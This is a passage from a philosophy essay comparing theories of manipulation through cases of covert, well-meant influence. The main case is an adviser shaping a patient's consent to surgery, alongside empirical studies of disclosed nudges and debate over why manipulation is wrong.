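The other measure is how the target would react to the statement. Dowding and Oprea agree with Klenk that manipulation is still manipulation after the target discovers it, but they think that disclosure by the influencer can reduce the degree of manipulation in a way that discovery cannot.

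Their reason is that whether an act is manipulative depends on the influencer's intentions. If the cafeteria manager puts up a sign, she offers her customers a reason and shows that she is willing for them to consider it, so her influence can now meet both conditions. If a customer works out the scheme alone, the manager's act is the same as before, and she still intended to leave him uninformed. Similarly, advertisers don't become more honest when people learn to resist them.

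This answers the argument from discovery without making hiddenness irrelevant, and it explains why a lucky guess by the target doesn't improve the influencer's conduct. It works less well for hypothetical disclosure. An influencer who would have been willing to explain herself but didn't has given the target no reason. Her willingness is evidence that she has nothing shameful to hide, and it may show that she is less manipulative than someone who would have lied. But unlike an actual explanation, it doesn't let the target take her purpose into account.

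### Would it work, and would the target accept it?

Imagining disclosure can help us answer whether the influence would still work if the influencer revealed it, and whether the target would accept it. These questions are easy to confuse, but the answer to either can be yes when the answer to the other is no.

If Nicole told Isaac that she had come because he seemed to feel worthless, her plan would probably fail. But he might not mind if he found out a year later, and might even be touched. In an example of Klenk's, Marianne is a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that provoke strong emotions. She also knows that the more radical people she follows want to provoke an emotional reaction in her. After browsing, she still feels more resentment towards the media and the Left, even though she knows about the influence and doesn't accept it. Dowding and Oprea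 say that her knowledge doesn't make it feel less manipulative, because she disagrees with the reasons behind the algorithm and can't override its effect.

Neither question alone separates manipulation from innocent influence. A friend who invents an errand to get the guest of honour to a surprise party could not reveal the plan without ruining it, but the guest is unlikely to complain. And if an influence were innocent whenever it still worked after disclosure, the teenager's announced nagging would be innocent too.

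Disclosure removes the secrecy, so we can't infer from a person's reaction to the disclosed version whether she would have objected to the secrecy. Maya might happily drink decaffeinated coffee if her husband told her about it, and still be annoyed to learn that he had been switching it for months. To find out whether she accepts a covert correction, we have to ask her about the covert version.

### What happens when researchers announce a nudge

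Whether an influence survives disclosure is partly an empirical question, and people are poor judges of what moves them. Nolan and colleagues (2008) gave California residents one of five door hangers encouraging them to save energy. The control hanger explained how to do it. Each of the others had a different message: saving energy protects the environment, benefits future generations, saves money, or is something most of their neighbours already do. The researchers measured household electricity use before and after. The message about neighbours had the largest effect, although people rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason for saving energy.

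People could read the whole message, and it told them something true. They apparently didn't notice its effect on them, though some may have known that they copied their neighbours but not liked to admit it. For Dowding and Oprea, the message can still meet both conditions, because they count anything that moves people as a possible reason, even if people don't recognize it as theirs. The message is a difficult case for the hiddenness view because people knew about it but not about its influence.

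In other experiments, researchers tell people about the influence itself. Shilo Rea, summarising one such experiment for Carnegie Mellon University, describes the common assumption that defaults work only on people who are unaware of them, and that those who knew would resist or even deliberately choose the opposite. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people state what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Some participants received a form with answers already ticked in favour of comfort, and others a form that favoured prolonging life, even if that meant more pain. The researchers told half the groups about the defaults before they first filled in the form, and the other half afterwards, before they filled it in again. The defaults influenced people's choices despite the disclosure.

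Hagmann (2014), in a talk also called *Warning*, reports that the disclosure told participants the researchers had assigned people to one default or the other, so the ticked answers carried no information about which was better. These participants therefore had good reason not to treat the default as a recommendation. Levy explains such effects by saying that people do treat defaults as recommendations, and the result suggests that defaults don't work only in that way. It doesn't show how else they work, though some participants may have had no settled preference about a hypothetical illness and been content to leave the form as it was.

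The most recent review of such experiments is a meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), which statistically combines 117 effects from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges affected behaviour somewhat more than covert ones, and disclosure made no difference to other outcomes. A 2023 version of the analysis, *'Fear of the Light'?*, concluded only that transparency does not make nudges less effective, so the apparent advantage of disclosure is less secure than the finding that it does little to weaken nudges.

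Even that finding may not extend far beyond defaults, which account for 88% of the effects. All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, and a patient listening to a surgeon is in a very different position from someone filling in an online form. Disclosure can also cover the default itself, its effect, or the intention behind it, which De Marco and Douglas distinguish. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* ends with a call to define which form of transparency respect for autonomy requires, a question that more experiments of the same kind cannot settle.

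The experiments weaken one argument for defining manipulation as hidden influence, namely that such influences lose their power once people know about them. The experiments also bear on Dowding and Oprea's claim that people who know what a nudge is for can reject it. Many don't, but this may be because they can't, because they agree with its purpose, or because they don't care enough to change their answer. Only those who can't reject it would be like Marianne. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people whether they endorsed the influence, and give those who didn't a good reason to resist it.

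Finding that a default has the same effect with and without a warning cannot show whether a disclosed nudge is still manipulation. A defender of the hiddenness view can say that the default was manipulation only without the warning, just as a surgeon can perform the same operation with or without consent. A critic can say that an influence that works the same way in both conditions must be manipulative in both or in neither. They can agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether manipulation depends on how an influence works or on what the influencer was willing to reveal.

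## How each theory classifies covert corrections

In each of the five versions of the story, Dana consents to an operation she has good reason to accept, and her adviser keeps quiet about how he influenced her. He puts the hospital's figures above a frightening story (*reordered evidence*), turns the death rate she already knows into "90% survive" (*counter-framing*), calms her until her estimate happens to be right (*direct change*), or takes away a newspaper that would have made her waver (*removed temptation*). The *indifferent adviser* also puts the figures above the story, but he does it for a fee and would have used false figures just as readily.

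Some of the theories offer only a necessary condition for manipulation, which can show that the adviser doesn't manipulate Dana but not that he does. To make the theories comparable, the table treats each necessary condition as sufficient too. "Yes" means that the adviser manipulates Dana, or at least acts manipulatively. "Unsettled" means that the wording of the theory allows either answer. "Depends on Dana" means that the answer depends on how she would react if he explained himself. The answers for *counter-framing* and *direct change* are based on the assumption that he wants her to feel as much fear as a risk of 10 in 100 warrants.

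| Theory | Reordered evidence | Counter-framing | Direct change | Removed temptation | Indifferent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiddenness, short formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiddenness plus exploitation | No | Unsettled | Unsettled | No | Unsettled |
| Bypassing, strict | No | No | Yes | Unsettled | No |
| Bypassing, loose | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | No |
| Norm-deviation, influencer's standards | No | No | Unsettled | No | Unsettled |
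| Norm-deviation, objective standards | No | No | Unsettled | No | No |
| Gorin | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | Yes |
| Klenk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renzo | No | Unsettled | Unsettled | No | No |
| Disclosure test | No | Depends on Dana | Depends on Dana | Depends on Dana | Yes |

### How the contested verdicts follow

Dana can see which paper is on top, but unless she knows how vivid stories affect readers, she won't realize that the order mattered. His influence is therefore hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, as it is in the other versions, so it counts as manipulation under the short formula.

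The fuller definition also requires exploitation. In *reordered evidence* and *removed temptation*, the adviser stops Dana's weakness for vivid stories from doing harm, which is close to the opposite of exploiting it. In *counter-framing* and *direct change*, he uses a weakness to correct an error, which raises the same question as the surgeon's choice of words. He is a manipulator if exploiting a weakness just means using it, but probably not if it means taking unfair advantage of it. The indifferent adviser is hard to place because he protects Dana from the same weakness but makes money by doing it.

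The adviser's tone of voice meets the strict bypassing view's condition for Dana's estimate, since it gives her nothing to reason about. She then reasons from the estimate to her decision, just as Ruth reasoned from her mother's invented visit. The loose view requires only that the decisive step not involve her rational capacities. In *counter-framing*, that step is the cheerful wording, so the adviser manipulates her there too. (An even looser view, which counts any non-rational influence, would include the order of the papers.) Neither the strict nor the loose view settles *removed temptation*. Taking the newspaper away doesn't engage Dana's reason, but it doesn't change her mind by some other route either. It leaves her with the decision she had already reached by reasoning.

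Under Noggle's theory, the adviser in *counter-framing* does not manipulate Dana, because he moves her estimate towards the truth and her fear towards what he considers fitting. *Direct change* is harder to classify. Her estimate becomes true, which is Noggle's ideal for beliefs, but people should also attend to the facts that matter to their decisions. Noggle counts it as manipulation when a charity keeps quiet about its managers' salaries, and the adviser keeps quiet about the most important figure. But Dana did not have that figure before he started, so he may not be making her fall further short of the ideal.

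Hanna's objective version raises a similar question, because its test is whether the influence makes someone's deliberation worse, and it doesn't specify worse than what. Dana deliberates no worse than before, but worse than she would have if the adviser had told her the figure or if her fear had driven her to ask for it.

The indifferent adviser gives Dana true figures and makes them easy to understand. If he also wants her to believe that he has no stake in her decision, he is manipulating her on Noggle's theory, because he is trying to give her a false belief. If he only hopes that she won't ask, the classification depends on whether his fee is relevant to a choice she is making on the basis of the hospital's own figures. On Hanna's version, he does not manipulate her, since her deliberation about the operation is as good as it was in *reordered evidence*.

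Gorin's definition covers several kinds of failure to track reasons, three of which Anne Barnhill distinguishes in her chapter of the collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk. A manipulator may aim at behaviour he thinks the target has no reason for. He may think she has reasons for it but not be moved by them himself, as with the indifferent adviser. Or he may use a method that does not reliably track her reasons, like a son who tricks his mother into going to the hospital when she needs to go. The advisers in *counter-framing* and *direct change* resemble the son, because their methods would have worked just as well if the operation had been a bad idea.

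Whether the adviser in *removed temptation* also resembles him depends on how much we count as part of the influence. Taking the newspaper away does not by itself track Dana's reasons, because it would keep her to a bad decision as firmly as to a good one. But if the influence includes the deliberation that led to her consent, it does track her reasons, because she would have refused if the figures had been worse, and the adviser would have had no consent to protect.

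Klenk's theory gives a definite answer here because it concerns only why the influencer chose his method. The adviser's purpose in taking the newspaper away was not to show Dana anything, so on this theory he acted manipulatively. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk remarks that people seem manipulative when they care about the outcome but not the process, and don't seem manipulative when they care about the process but not the outcome. The well-meaning advisers in *counter-framing*, *direct change* and *removed temptation* all care about the outcome.

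The verdict on *counter-framing* depends on why the adviser chooses his words, though. Suppose he says "90% survive" because he thinks fear is stopping Dana from taking in a figure she knows. He is then trying to help her respond to a reason, so under Klenk's theory he isn't manipulating her, although he uses the same words.

On Renzo's theory, the adviser manipulates Dana only if she falls short in responding to her reasons and he intends this. In *counter-framing* and *direct change*, she consents because she thinks the risk is low enough. That is a good reason to consent, but she came to believe it in a bad way, and Renzo's definition doesn't settle whether this counts as acting for the wrong reason. It is also unclear, as with the depressed patient's doctor, whether the adviser intends the shortfall. Renzo does want his theory to cover paternalistic manipulation. According to the Stanford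 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people who manipulate you for your own good still impose an end on you, namely that you achieve your goal. This explains what is wrong with such manipulators, but it doesn't help us tell whether Dana's adviser is one.

The adviser in *reordered evidence* passes the disclosure test. He could tell Dana, "Start with the figures, because the story makes them hard to take in." This would probably work just as well, and she might thank him. The indifferent adviser would have to admit that he would have lied to her for money, and she would then have no reason to rely on his papers until she had checked them. In the other versions, the result depends on Dana. In *removed temptation*, for instance, an explanation would remind her of the story he was trying to keep out of her mind.

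Dowding and Oprea use disclosure only to measure the degree of manipulation. If the adviser in *reordered evidence* intends to hide his reason for the order, and doesn't merely leave it unmentioned, he fails their honesty condition and is slightly manipulative. But on Klenk's theory, an act is either manipulative or not.

### Where the theories disagree

*Reordered evidence* is manipulation only under the short formula. Unlike Klenk's unnoticed nurse, Dana's adviser is trying to influence a decision, so the example is a fair test of the formula. Yet a good teacher does much the same when she works through an easy example before a hard one, knowing her students would otherwise give up. It is hard to believe that she manipulates them just because they haven't noticed. If she doesn't, hidden influence is not sufficient for manipulation.

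The adviser's ordering of the papers is innocent because it lets Dana take in both documents. The fact that one of them had to go on top would not be enough to excuse it, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. In the same way, the adviser could not have excused putting the newspaper story on top to scare Dana out of the operation. The short formula can't distinguish the two orders by their effects, because Dana is no more aware of one order's effect than of the other's.

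The theories disagree about *Counter-framing* because some classify influence by the mental states it leaves Dana in and others by the method used. On the norm-deviation view, the adviser doesn't manipulate Dana, because he leaves her estimate and her fear closer to what they should be. The loose bypassing view, Gorin's theory and Klenk's theory all count him as a manipulator because of his method. Intuitions about this version are not much help, since some people will think that he merely undoes the damage the newspaper did.

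*Direct change* is a better guide because the result is just as good but the route to it has no merit. The adviser knows the one number Dana needs, but instead of telling her, he alters her mood until she happens to believe it. I assume most people would call this manipulation, and the theories about the route explain why.

Noggle could reach the same verdict by adding to his theory the ideal that beliefs should rest on evidence. The addition is natural, since a lucky guess is hardly an ideal belief. The adviser would then be trying to give Dana a new estimate that falls short of this ideal, even though it is correct. But the theory's verdicts would then also depend on how Dana forms her estimate. That makes its verdict on *counter-framing* doubtful, because there too her new estimate rests partly on something that isn't evidence.

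Dana reads and thinks the same things in *indifferent adviser* as in *reordered evidence*. Theories based only on what happens in the target's mind must therefore classify the two cases the same way, as the loose bypassing view does. Gorin and Klenk classify them differently because the advisers have different motives. But our reaction to the indifferent adviser may be due as much to his secret fee as to his indifference. If he admitted everything, as the solar-panel seller does, and Dana checked the figures herself, few people would say he had manipulated her into consenting.

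Klenk's distinction between manipulative conduct and manipulated behaviour applies to the indifferent adviser as well as the seller. When theories seem to contradict each other about the adviser, one may be about his conduct and the other about the behaviour it produces.

### Choosing between the theories

A good theory of manipulation should fit the judgments people hold most firmly and find something that all cases of manipulation have in common. It should also give guidance in cases nobody has thought about yet and explain why people care whether someone manipulated them. A theory can do well by one of these criteria and badly by another, so the choice between theories depends partly on how much weight each criterion deserves.

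It is fairly clear that the adviser does not manipulate Dana in *reordered evidence* and that he does in *direct change*, but the other three versions are less clear. Gorin's theory, Klenk's theory and both bypassing views match these judgments. The short formula misclassifies *reordered evidence*, and the fuller hiddenness definition, the norm-deviation view and Renzo's theory do not clearly classify *direct change* either way. Of the four theories that match, the strict bypassing view is the least promising because it can't count ordinary lies as manipulation.

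The hiddenness view does better by the other criteria. It picks out one feature, and we can often check for it by asking people what they noticed. It also explains a complaint Dana could make in every version, including *reordered evidence*: "You were steering me and I didn't know." In his paper on online manipulation, Klenk cites evidence that people dislike not knowing how others treat them, even when they learn that they may be better off for it. He thinks his theory can account for this because, on that theory, manipulators don't care whether their targets understand the wider situation. But the adviser in *reordered evidence* wants Dana to understand her operation, and leaves her uninformed only about himself. If she resents that, the hiddenness view explains her resentment and Klenk's theory does not.

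Another argument for the hiddenness view applies specifically to covert corrections. The influencer may be wrong that his influence is a correction, and secrecy prevents the target from telling him so. The hiddenness view classifies the influence only by whether Dana knew what was going on, so the classification doesn't depend on the influencer's judgment. This is a serious advantage, though it supports a rule about when advisers should explain themselves at least as well as it supports a definition of manipulation.

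Noggle's theory has the opposite problem. People who covertly correct someone intend, by definition, to bring her closer to what her reasons support, so his theory classifies almost none of them as manipulators unless they use a faulty state of mind as a means. In practice, the classification depends heavily on what influencers believe about their own methods.

Still, the norm-deviation view explains why the same soothing voice can be a kindness on one occasion and an abuse on another, which its rivals find difficult to explain. It also treats manipulation as an attempt to lead people astray, which fits the disapproval the word usually carries. Galletti (2024) argues in *Etica della manipolazione* that norm-based views are the ones that capture what the different types of manipulation have in common. Klenk's theory is also norm-based, so this argument doesn't favour Noggle's theory over his.

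Klenk claims that his own theory is more unified because it needs norms only for the influencer. Noggle can explain many of Klenk's cases with the norms he already has, but Klenk's argument applies to *direct change*, where he needs no new ideal to reach the right verdict.

The loose bypassing view explains the same verdict by what happens to Dana, so we do not need to investigate her adviser's motives. That is an advantage if the question is whether her consent is sound. But the view still has trouble with vivid cigarette warnings. On Klenk's theory, whether the government acted manipulatively depends on why it chose the pictures. Officials acted manipulatively if they would have been as happy with any image that cut sales, but not if they chose the pictures because they make a real danger vivid.

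Renzo's theory considers both the result of an influence and how the influence produces it, and it requires an intention to undermine someone's response to her reasons. It is therefore the least likely to classify innocent people as manipulators, and its verdict on *removed temptation* is the most natural. The theory would also count *direct change* as manipulation if Renzo specified that a person acts for the wrong reason whenever something other than evidence produced the belief she acts on, and that knowingly using such a method is enough for the intention. It would then be a strong rival to Klenk's.

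Klenk suggests testing for manipulation with causal models that compare the influencer's choice with the alternatives. Roughly, someone manipulates if he could have used a method that reveals reasons and chose one that doesn't. Advisers can apply this test without modelling. In *direct change*, the adviser had the figure but chose to rely on his voice. In *removed temptation*, he could have reminded Dana that she had already read the story and taken it into account. But the test is not equivalent to Klenk's definition, because the indifferent adviser manipulates under the definition even though he chose the method that reveals reasons. To classify him as a manipulator, we would need to know what he would have done if lying had benefited him more.

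The disclosure test is easier to use in advance, because an adviser can ask himself what he would say if Dana asked why he spoke that way. It works less well as a definition. If his calm voice still worked on Dana after he had explained it, and she didn't mind, he would pass the test even though she still wouldn't know where her estimate came from.

On balance, Klenk's theory does best with covert corrections, because it classifies the two clear versions correctly with a single condition. It agrees with the loose bypassing view about the first three versions in the table, because the adviser who wants Dana to grasp her reasons also chooses a method that works through her grasp of them, and the other advisers do neither. But Klenk's definition is so broad that the adviser who takes away a newspaper acts manipulatively, and so does a host who dims the lights. Anyone who finds the definition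 too broad has good reason to prefer a more precise version of Renzo's theory.

### Whether any definition can settle it

Felicia Ackerman denies that any one feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, so she would not expect the comparison to show that one theory is right. She thinks the concept has "combinatorial vagueness", so people can agree on which features are present and still disagree about whether to call the influence manipulation. This would explain why *counter-framing* is hard to classify. The adviser plays on a non-rational impulse, but he applies no pressure, says nothing false, and arguably leaves Dana's deliberation no worse than before.

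Cohen (2025) builds a full theory on a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that, on his account, make an influence resemble operating a mechanism:

- the influencer intends to influence the target in this mechanical way;
- he gets into the target's head;
- he exploits her psychological vulnerabilities;
- the influence is not transparent;
- it has effects she does not want;
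- it departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Secrecy is therefore one feature among several. All five advisers are secretive to some extent, so each version somewhat resembles manipulation. *Direct change* also has most of the other features. The adviser acts directly on Dana's mind, uses her fear to produce a number, and does something patients don't expect from people who have the figures. *Reordered evidence* has little besides the secrecy, and *Counter-framing* falls somewhere between the two. *Removed temptation* involves little direct action on her mind, since the adviser only touches a newspaper. This ranking is more believable than many of the table's sharp verdicts, and it preserves what is right about the hiddenness view without making secrecy decisive.

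Gorin, who has offered a definition of his own, welcomed Cohen's book as a new way to understand something that evades traditional conceptual analysis. But the approach gives less guidance than a definition would. Cohen's features come in degrees, and two people who agree about all of them can weigh them differently. If one thinks unwanted effects matter most and the other thinks exploiting a vulnerability does, they will disagree about *counter-framing*, and they can't use the theory to settle who is right. It may also be hard to explain on this theory why the label matters. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature is present in every case of manipulation. Calling an influence manipulation would then describe something about its general character, but we would still have to find out whether it involved anything objectionable.

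When someone calls an influence manipulative, Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position pragmatic, in contrast to Ackerman's and Cohen's, because it doesn't depend on showing that a definition is impossible. Cass Sunstein takes a similar approach in proposing a legal right against manipulation. He doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough to identify what governments should regulate.

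Barnhill uses Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign to show how theories can diverge on a real case. The campaign built a database of people who might vote for him, recorded which issues each cared about most, and sent them information about his positions on those issues. Barnhill assumes for the sake of argument that all of it was true. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, the campaign did not manipulate these voters psychologically, because it improved their understanding. On Sunstein's 2016 definition, the answer depends on whether it is enough for voters to think about only some of a candidate's policies, and on Noggle's theory, it depends on how broadly informed a voter should be. Two people could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about the campaign, because they disagree about how much thought and information voters should put into their decisions.

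Barnhill gives three reasons for not trying to settle such cases by defining manipulation. Philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition, so they would bring different ones to the same public debate and confuse it. Even if they agreed, the important practical questions would still be whether an influence is objectionable and what anyone should do about it. A definition may also exclude influences that deserve attention. If a hospital adopted the norm-deviation view and asked only whether its staff manipulated patients, it might never examine *counter-framing*, because that view doesn't count the adviser as manipulating.

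She proposes asking, among other things, whether the influence is covert, whether it misleads, whether it plays on a weakness, whether any emotions it causes are appropriate, and whether it fails to engage people in deliberation the situation calls for. For Dana's adviser, the answers are more informative than a verdict. In *reordered evidence*, only the answer about covertness is troubling, and he could address it by adding a sentence of explanation. In *direct change*, an explanation would not be enough, because Dana would still lack the figure.

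Barnhill's advice still relies on the theories, which she recommends using to find the features worth asking about. *Indifferent adviser* shows why they are needed. Barnhill's questions are mostly about the influence and its effects on the target, so apart from the adviser's secret fee, the answers would be the same as in *reordered evidence*. Without Gorin or Klenk, we might not think to ask whether the indifferent adviser would have used false figures.

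Some institutions also need a yes-or-no answer about whether someone was manipulated. If manipulation invalidates consent, as medical ethicists widely hold, a hospital can't decide whether it may operate on Dana by finding that her consent is somewhat manipulated. Barnhill could reply that the hospital should instead require patients to understand the risk they are accepting. Dana would meet that requirement in *reordered evidence* but not in *direct change*, where her estimate is right but she has no idea why. This rule seems better, and the hospital could apply it without deciding what manipulation is.

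## Whether a covert correction can be wrong without being manipulation

A rule that patients must understand the risks they accept would count against *direct change*, whether or not Dana's adviser manipulates her. He might still try to defend himself like this:

1. Manipulation is wrong because it has some feature F, such as harming people or undermining their autonomy.
2. This correction does not have F.
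3. So there is nothing wrong with this correction.

The conclusion doesn't follow. At most, the premises show that the correction isn't wrong for the reason that makes manipulation wrong. Suppose the adviser found out about the frightening newspaper story by reading Dana's diary, and then gave her the papers in the helpful order. She reasons well about her operation, but he has invaded her privacy. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) treats privacy, exploitation and manipulation as separate objections to using AI and people's data to shape their behaviour, so an influence that avoids one objection may still be open to the others.

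The argument would work if F were the only thing that could make any act wrong, so someone who thinks that only harm matters could accept it for a harmless correction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, philosophers who think that even manipulation is wrong only because it harms the target. If that were true, manipulating people for their own good could never be even pro tanto wrong, and defenders of nudges could end the debate by pointing out that nudges help people.

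The first premise is doubtful too, because some philosophers deny that manipulation is always wrong, even pro tanto. If they are right, whether the adviser manipulated Dana doesn't settle whether he wronged her. We have to ask which of the proposed explanations of the wrong apply to a correction meant to help.

### Lost autonomy

The most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy. Susser and colleagues say that using information about people to influence their decisions both damages their interests and threatens their autonomy.

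Manipulation can support a person's autonomy. In one example, Irving manipulates Tonya to keep her from going back on her decision to leave an abusive partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is plausible that his act is not wrong on balance, but also that helping her without manipulation would have been morally better. If both judgments are right, his act is pro tanto wrong even though it protects her autonomous choice.

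Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could deny that Irving does anything wrong. Or they could say that he briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy while increasing it overall. This explains both judgments, but it won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it later.

Whether Irving makes Tonya less autonomous depends on his tactic, which the example doesn't specify. If he falsely tells her that her partner has found someone else, she bases her decisions that evening on a lie. If he asks her sister to call at the hour when Tonya usually weakens, Tonya doesn't seem less autonomous at any point, even if he never tells her the reason for the call. *Removed temptation* is more like the phone call, because Dana acts on a decision she reached by herself.

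Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our obligation not to manipulate people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She says manipulators usually rely on their targets to make the choice themselves, so they don't take away anyone's ability to choose. She also says an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through conduct that we could fairly call manipulative.

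One reply to Buss is that autonomy includes the ability to achieve the ends one has chosen, and that false beliefs reduce this ability. This is a good objection to deception, but not to an accurate correction. In *direct change*, Dana ends up with a true estimate of the risk, which makes her more likely to get what she wants. To object on grounds of autonomy, we have to say that autonomous people decide for reasons they grasp, and that Dana doesn't grasp why the risk is 10 in 100. That objection is plausible, but it doesn't apply to *reordered evidence*, where she has read and understood the figures.

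Another reply is that manipulation isn't wrong if an autonomous person would consent to it. Whether the adviser acted wrongly would then depend on what Dana would accept, and he can't learn that just by establishing that the operation is good for her.

### Imposing an end

Renzo thinks manipulators turn a person's agency against itself and use it for their own ends. He bases this on Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. Although paternalistic manipulators care about their target's happiness, he thinks even they impose an end on her, because they don't treat her as free to choose "whether to pursue [her] own ends and how".

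Someone can want something for another person without imposing it. A friend who drives Dana to the hospital also wants her to have the operation, but she can ask him to turn round. In *reordered evidence*, the adviser leaves her just as free. If the figures had been worse, she would have refused the operation, and nothing he did would have stopped her. In *direct change*, he changes the estimate on which her decision depends, so Renzo's complaint is much stronger.

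The complaint also has some force in *removed temptation*, although Renzo's definition does not seem to count that version as manipulation. Dana responded well to her reasons when she consented. But she was free to have second thoughts, even foolish ones, and the adviser decided that she should not have them that morning. If this was wrong, he wronged her by imposing an end on her, without manipulating her. The wrong may be slight, and there is none if she had asked him to keep such stories from her.

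Many people would call the adviser paternalistic. Fahmy notes in *Kantian Perspectives* that philosophers disagree about whether paternalism must restrict someone's freedom. Dana can still refuse the operation, so the charge is easier to make on a broad account such as Seana Shiffrin's, which doesn't require a restriction of freedom. Either way, we don't have to decide whether he manipulated her before asking whether he was entitled to substitute his judgment for hers.

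### Infringing some other right

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation is wrong because it impairs people's reasoning or prevents them from acting autonomously. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. In two of her cases, as Parmer describes them, a saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits so that he will then pay more for a sweater, and a negotiator plays on a man's ego. Gibert thinks that neither does anything wrong, though both make someone reason worse. But it would be wrong to dredge up sensitive information about the man so that he is too ashamed to negotiate well. Parmer suggests that he could complain about his privacy even if he couldn't complain about manipulation.

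Gibert's view works well in Dana's case if her adviser is responsible for informing her. Patients have a right to know the main risks of a treatment, and this right doesn't depend on a theory of manipulation. The adviser infringes it in *direct change* by keeping the figure from her. He doesn't infringe it in *counter-framing*, where she already knows the figure, or in *reordered evidence*, where he gives it to her.

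The view is less convincing if he is only an acquaintance who happens to know the figure, has no duty to tell her, and soothes her until her estimate is correct without mentioning the risk. It is hard to name a right that he infringes, but many people would still feel that he had treated her badly. Gibert could appeal to a right against interference with one's mind, which Thomas Douglas discusses in a 2026 book. But people calm each other with their tone of voice all the time, so the right would have to forbid his use of tone and allow most others. It would then look very much like a right against manipulation.

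Parmer makes a similar objection using one of Gibert's examples. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer thinks this is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights and it would be odd to have a right against being misled but none against being manipulated. The charge is a little unfair, since people recognize duties not to mislead for reasons unrelated to this debate. The objection is stronger for manipulation by pressure. Noggle observed in 1996 that people who would never assault or steal from one another often manipulate their friends and families. If a father makes his daughter feel guilty enough to cancel a holiday, it is not obvious which of her other rights he has infringed.

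Renzo criticizes Gibert's view in *Manipulation and Practical Agency*. Based on his own theory, he could reply that using someone's agency for one's own ends wrongs her even if it infringes no other right. This would explain the complaint against the acquaintance, if soothing Dana in this way counts as using her agency. Gibert could answer that Renzo has only described another right, a right not to be used. They would then still disagree about whether this right exists independently of manipulation.

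Parmer also denies that Gibert's harmless cases show that manipulation is innocent unless it infringes another right. He holds that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that it always needs a special justification. Sometimes the justification removes the complaint. Knocking people out is wrong by default, for example, but boxers may do it to each other because the conventions of boxing allow it. Parmer suggests that similar conventions permit some manipulation in games, in court and in business. In other cases the complaint remains but something else outweighs it, as when someone breaks a promise to save many lives and still owes the other person an apology.

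Dana did not enter a contest with her adviser, so he can't appeal to conventions like those of boxing. If he manipulates her and manipulation is wrong by default, the benefit to her may outweigh her complaint but doesn't remove it. He would still owe her at least an explanation.

### Mistakes, and manipulation that may not be bad

Noggle now holds that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes and mistakes are bad. This view gives him little basis for objecting to an accurate correction. Dana's estimate was wrong before the adviser soothed her and right afterwards, so the adviser has removed a mistake without adding one, unless we count her lack of evidence as a mistake. Noggle can still criticize the adviser on other grounds, as he does with sincere influencers who turn out not to be manipulators.

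The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether Noggle's explanation adequately captures the experience of manipulation as a violation, and reports Cohen's doubt that mistakes are bad in the right way. If someone misreads a timetable and misses her train, nobody has wronged her. If a rival had tricked her into misreading it, she would resent the rival more than the mistake. Noggle can explain some of this by saying that it is worse to cause a mistake on purpose. But if she partly resents having been handled by someone else, that part of her resentment could be just as reasonable when the handling leaves her with a true belief.

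Gorin holds that the depressed patient's doctor does nothing even pro tanto wrong, but his two reasons apply only partly to Dana's adviser. One applies, because the adviser aims at what Dana has good reason to do from her own point of view. The other is that the patient responds inadequately to reasons, and in *direct change* it isn't clear that Dana does, because she has not seen the figures and might have responded to them well. *Counter-framing* is closer to Gorin's case, since Dana knows the figure but fear keeps her from using it properly.

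Gorin's appeal to inadequate responses needs a limit. Most people respond imperfectly to reasons when they are ill or frightened, and an influencer could use that to justify managing them. The appeal is easier to accept when the patient can't correct the problem even with ordinary help, such as a clear explanation or another day to think. Dana might only need to hear why the story affected her so strongly.

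Cohen goes further than Gorin and argues that manipulation is neither pro tanto wrong nor inherently bad. Even if no wrong-making feature is present in every case, as he claims, manipulation could still be bad in some weaker way. So he adds that manipulation works as a "social lubricant", helping people to cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand one another where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. He thinks it is implausible that something so important to a good life is inherently bad.

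Something can be indispensable and still be bad in some respect. Surgery is indispensable, but the wound is bad, and surgeons would avoid it if they could. Cohen could reply that nobody regrets tact in this way. If a host quietly seats a shy guest beside someone easy to talk to, few people would wish the host had reasoned with the guest about shyness instead.

This reply is persuasive for the host, but less so for Dana's adviser. In *direct change*, he could have told her the figure, and she would probably have preferred that. Even if Cohen is right about manipulation in general, his argument doesn't show that manipulation is harmless where an open explanation would have worked. But it does undermine any attempt to condemn the adviser merely by calling him a manipulator.

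### What concealment costs the target

In *reordered evidence*, the adviser's only apparent fault is that he doesn't tell Dana he is influencing her. She can lose something as a result, even if her reasoning is sound.

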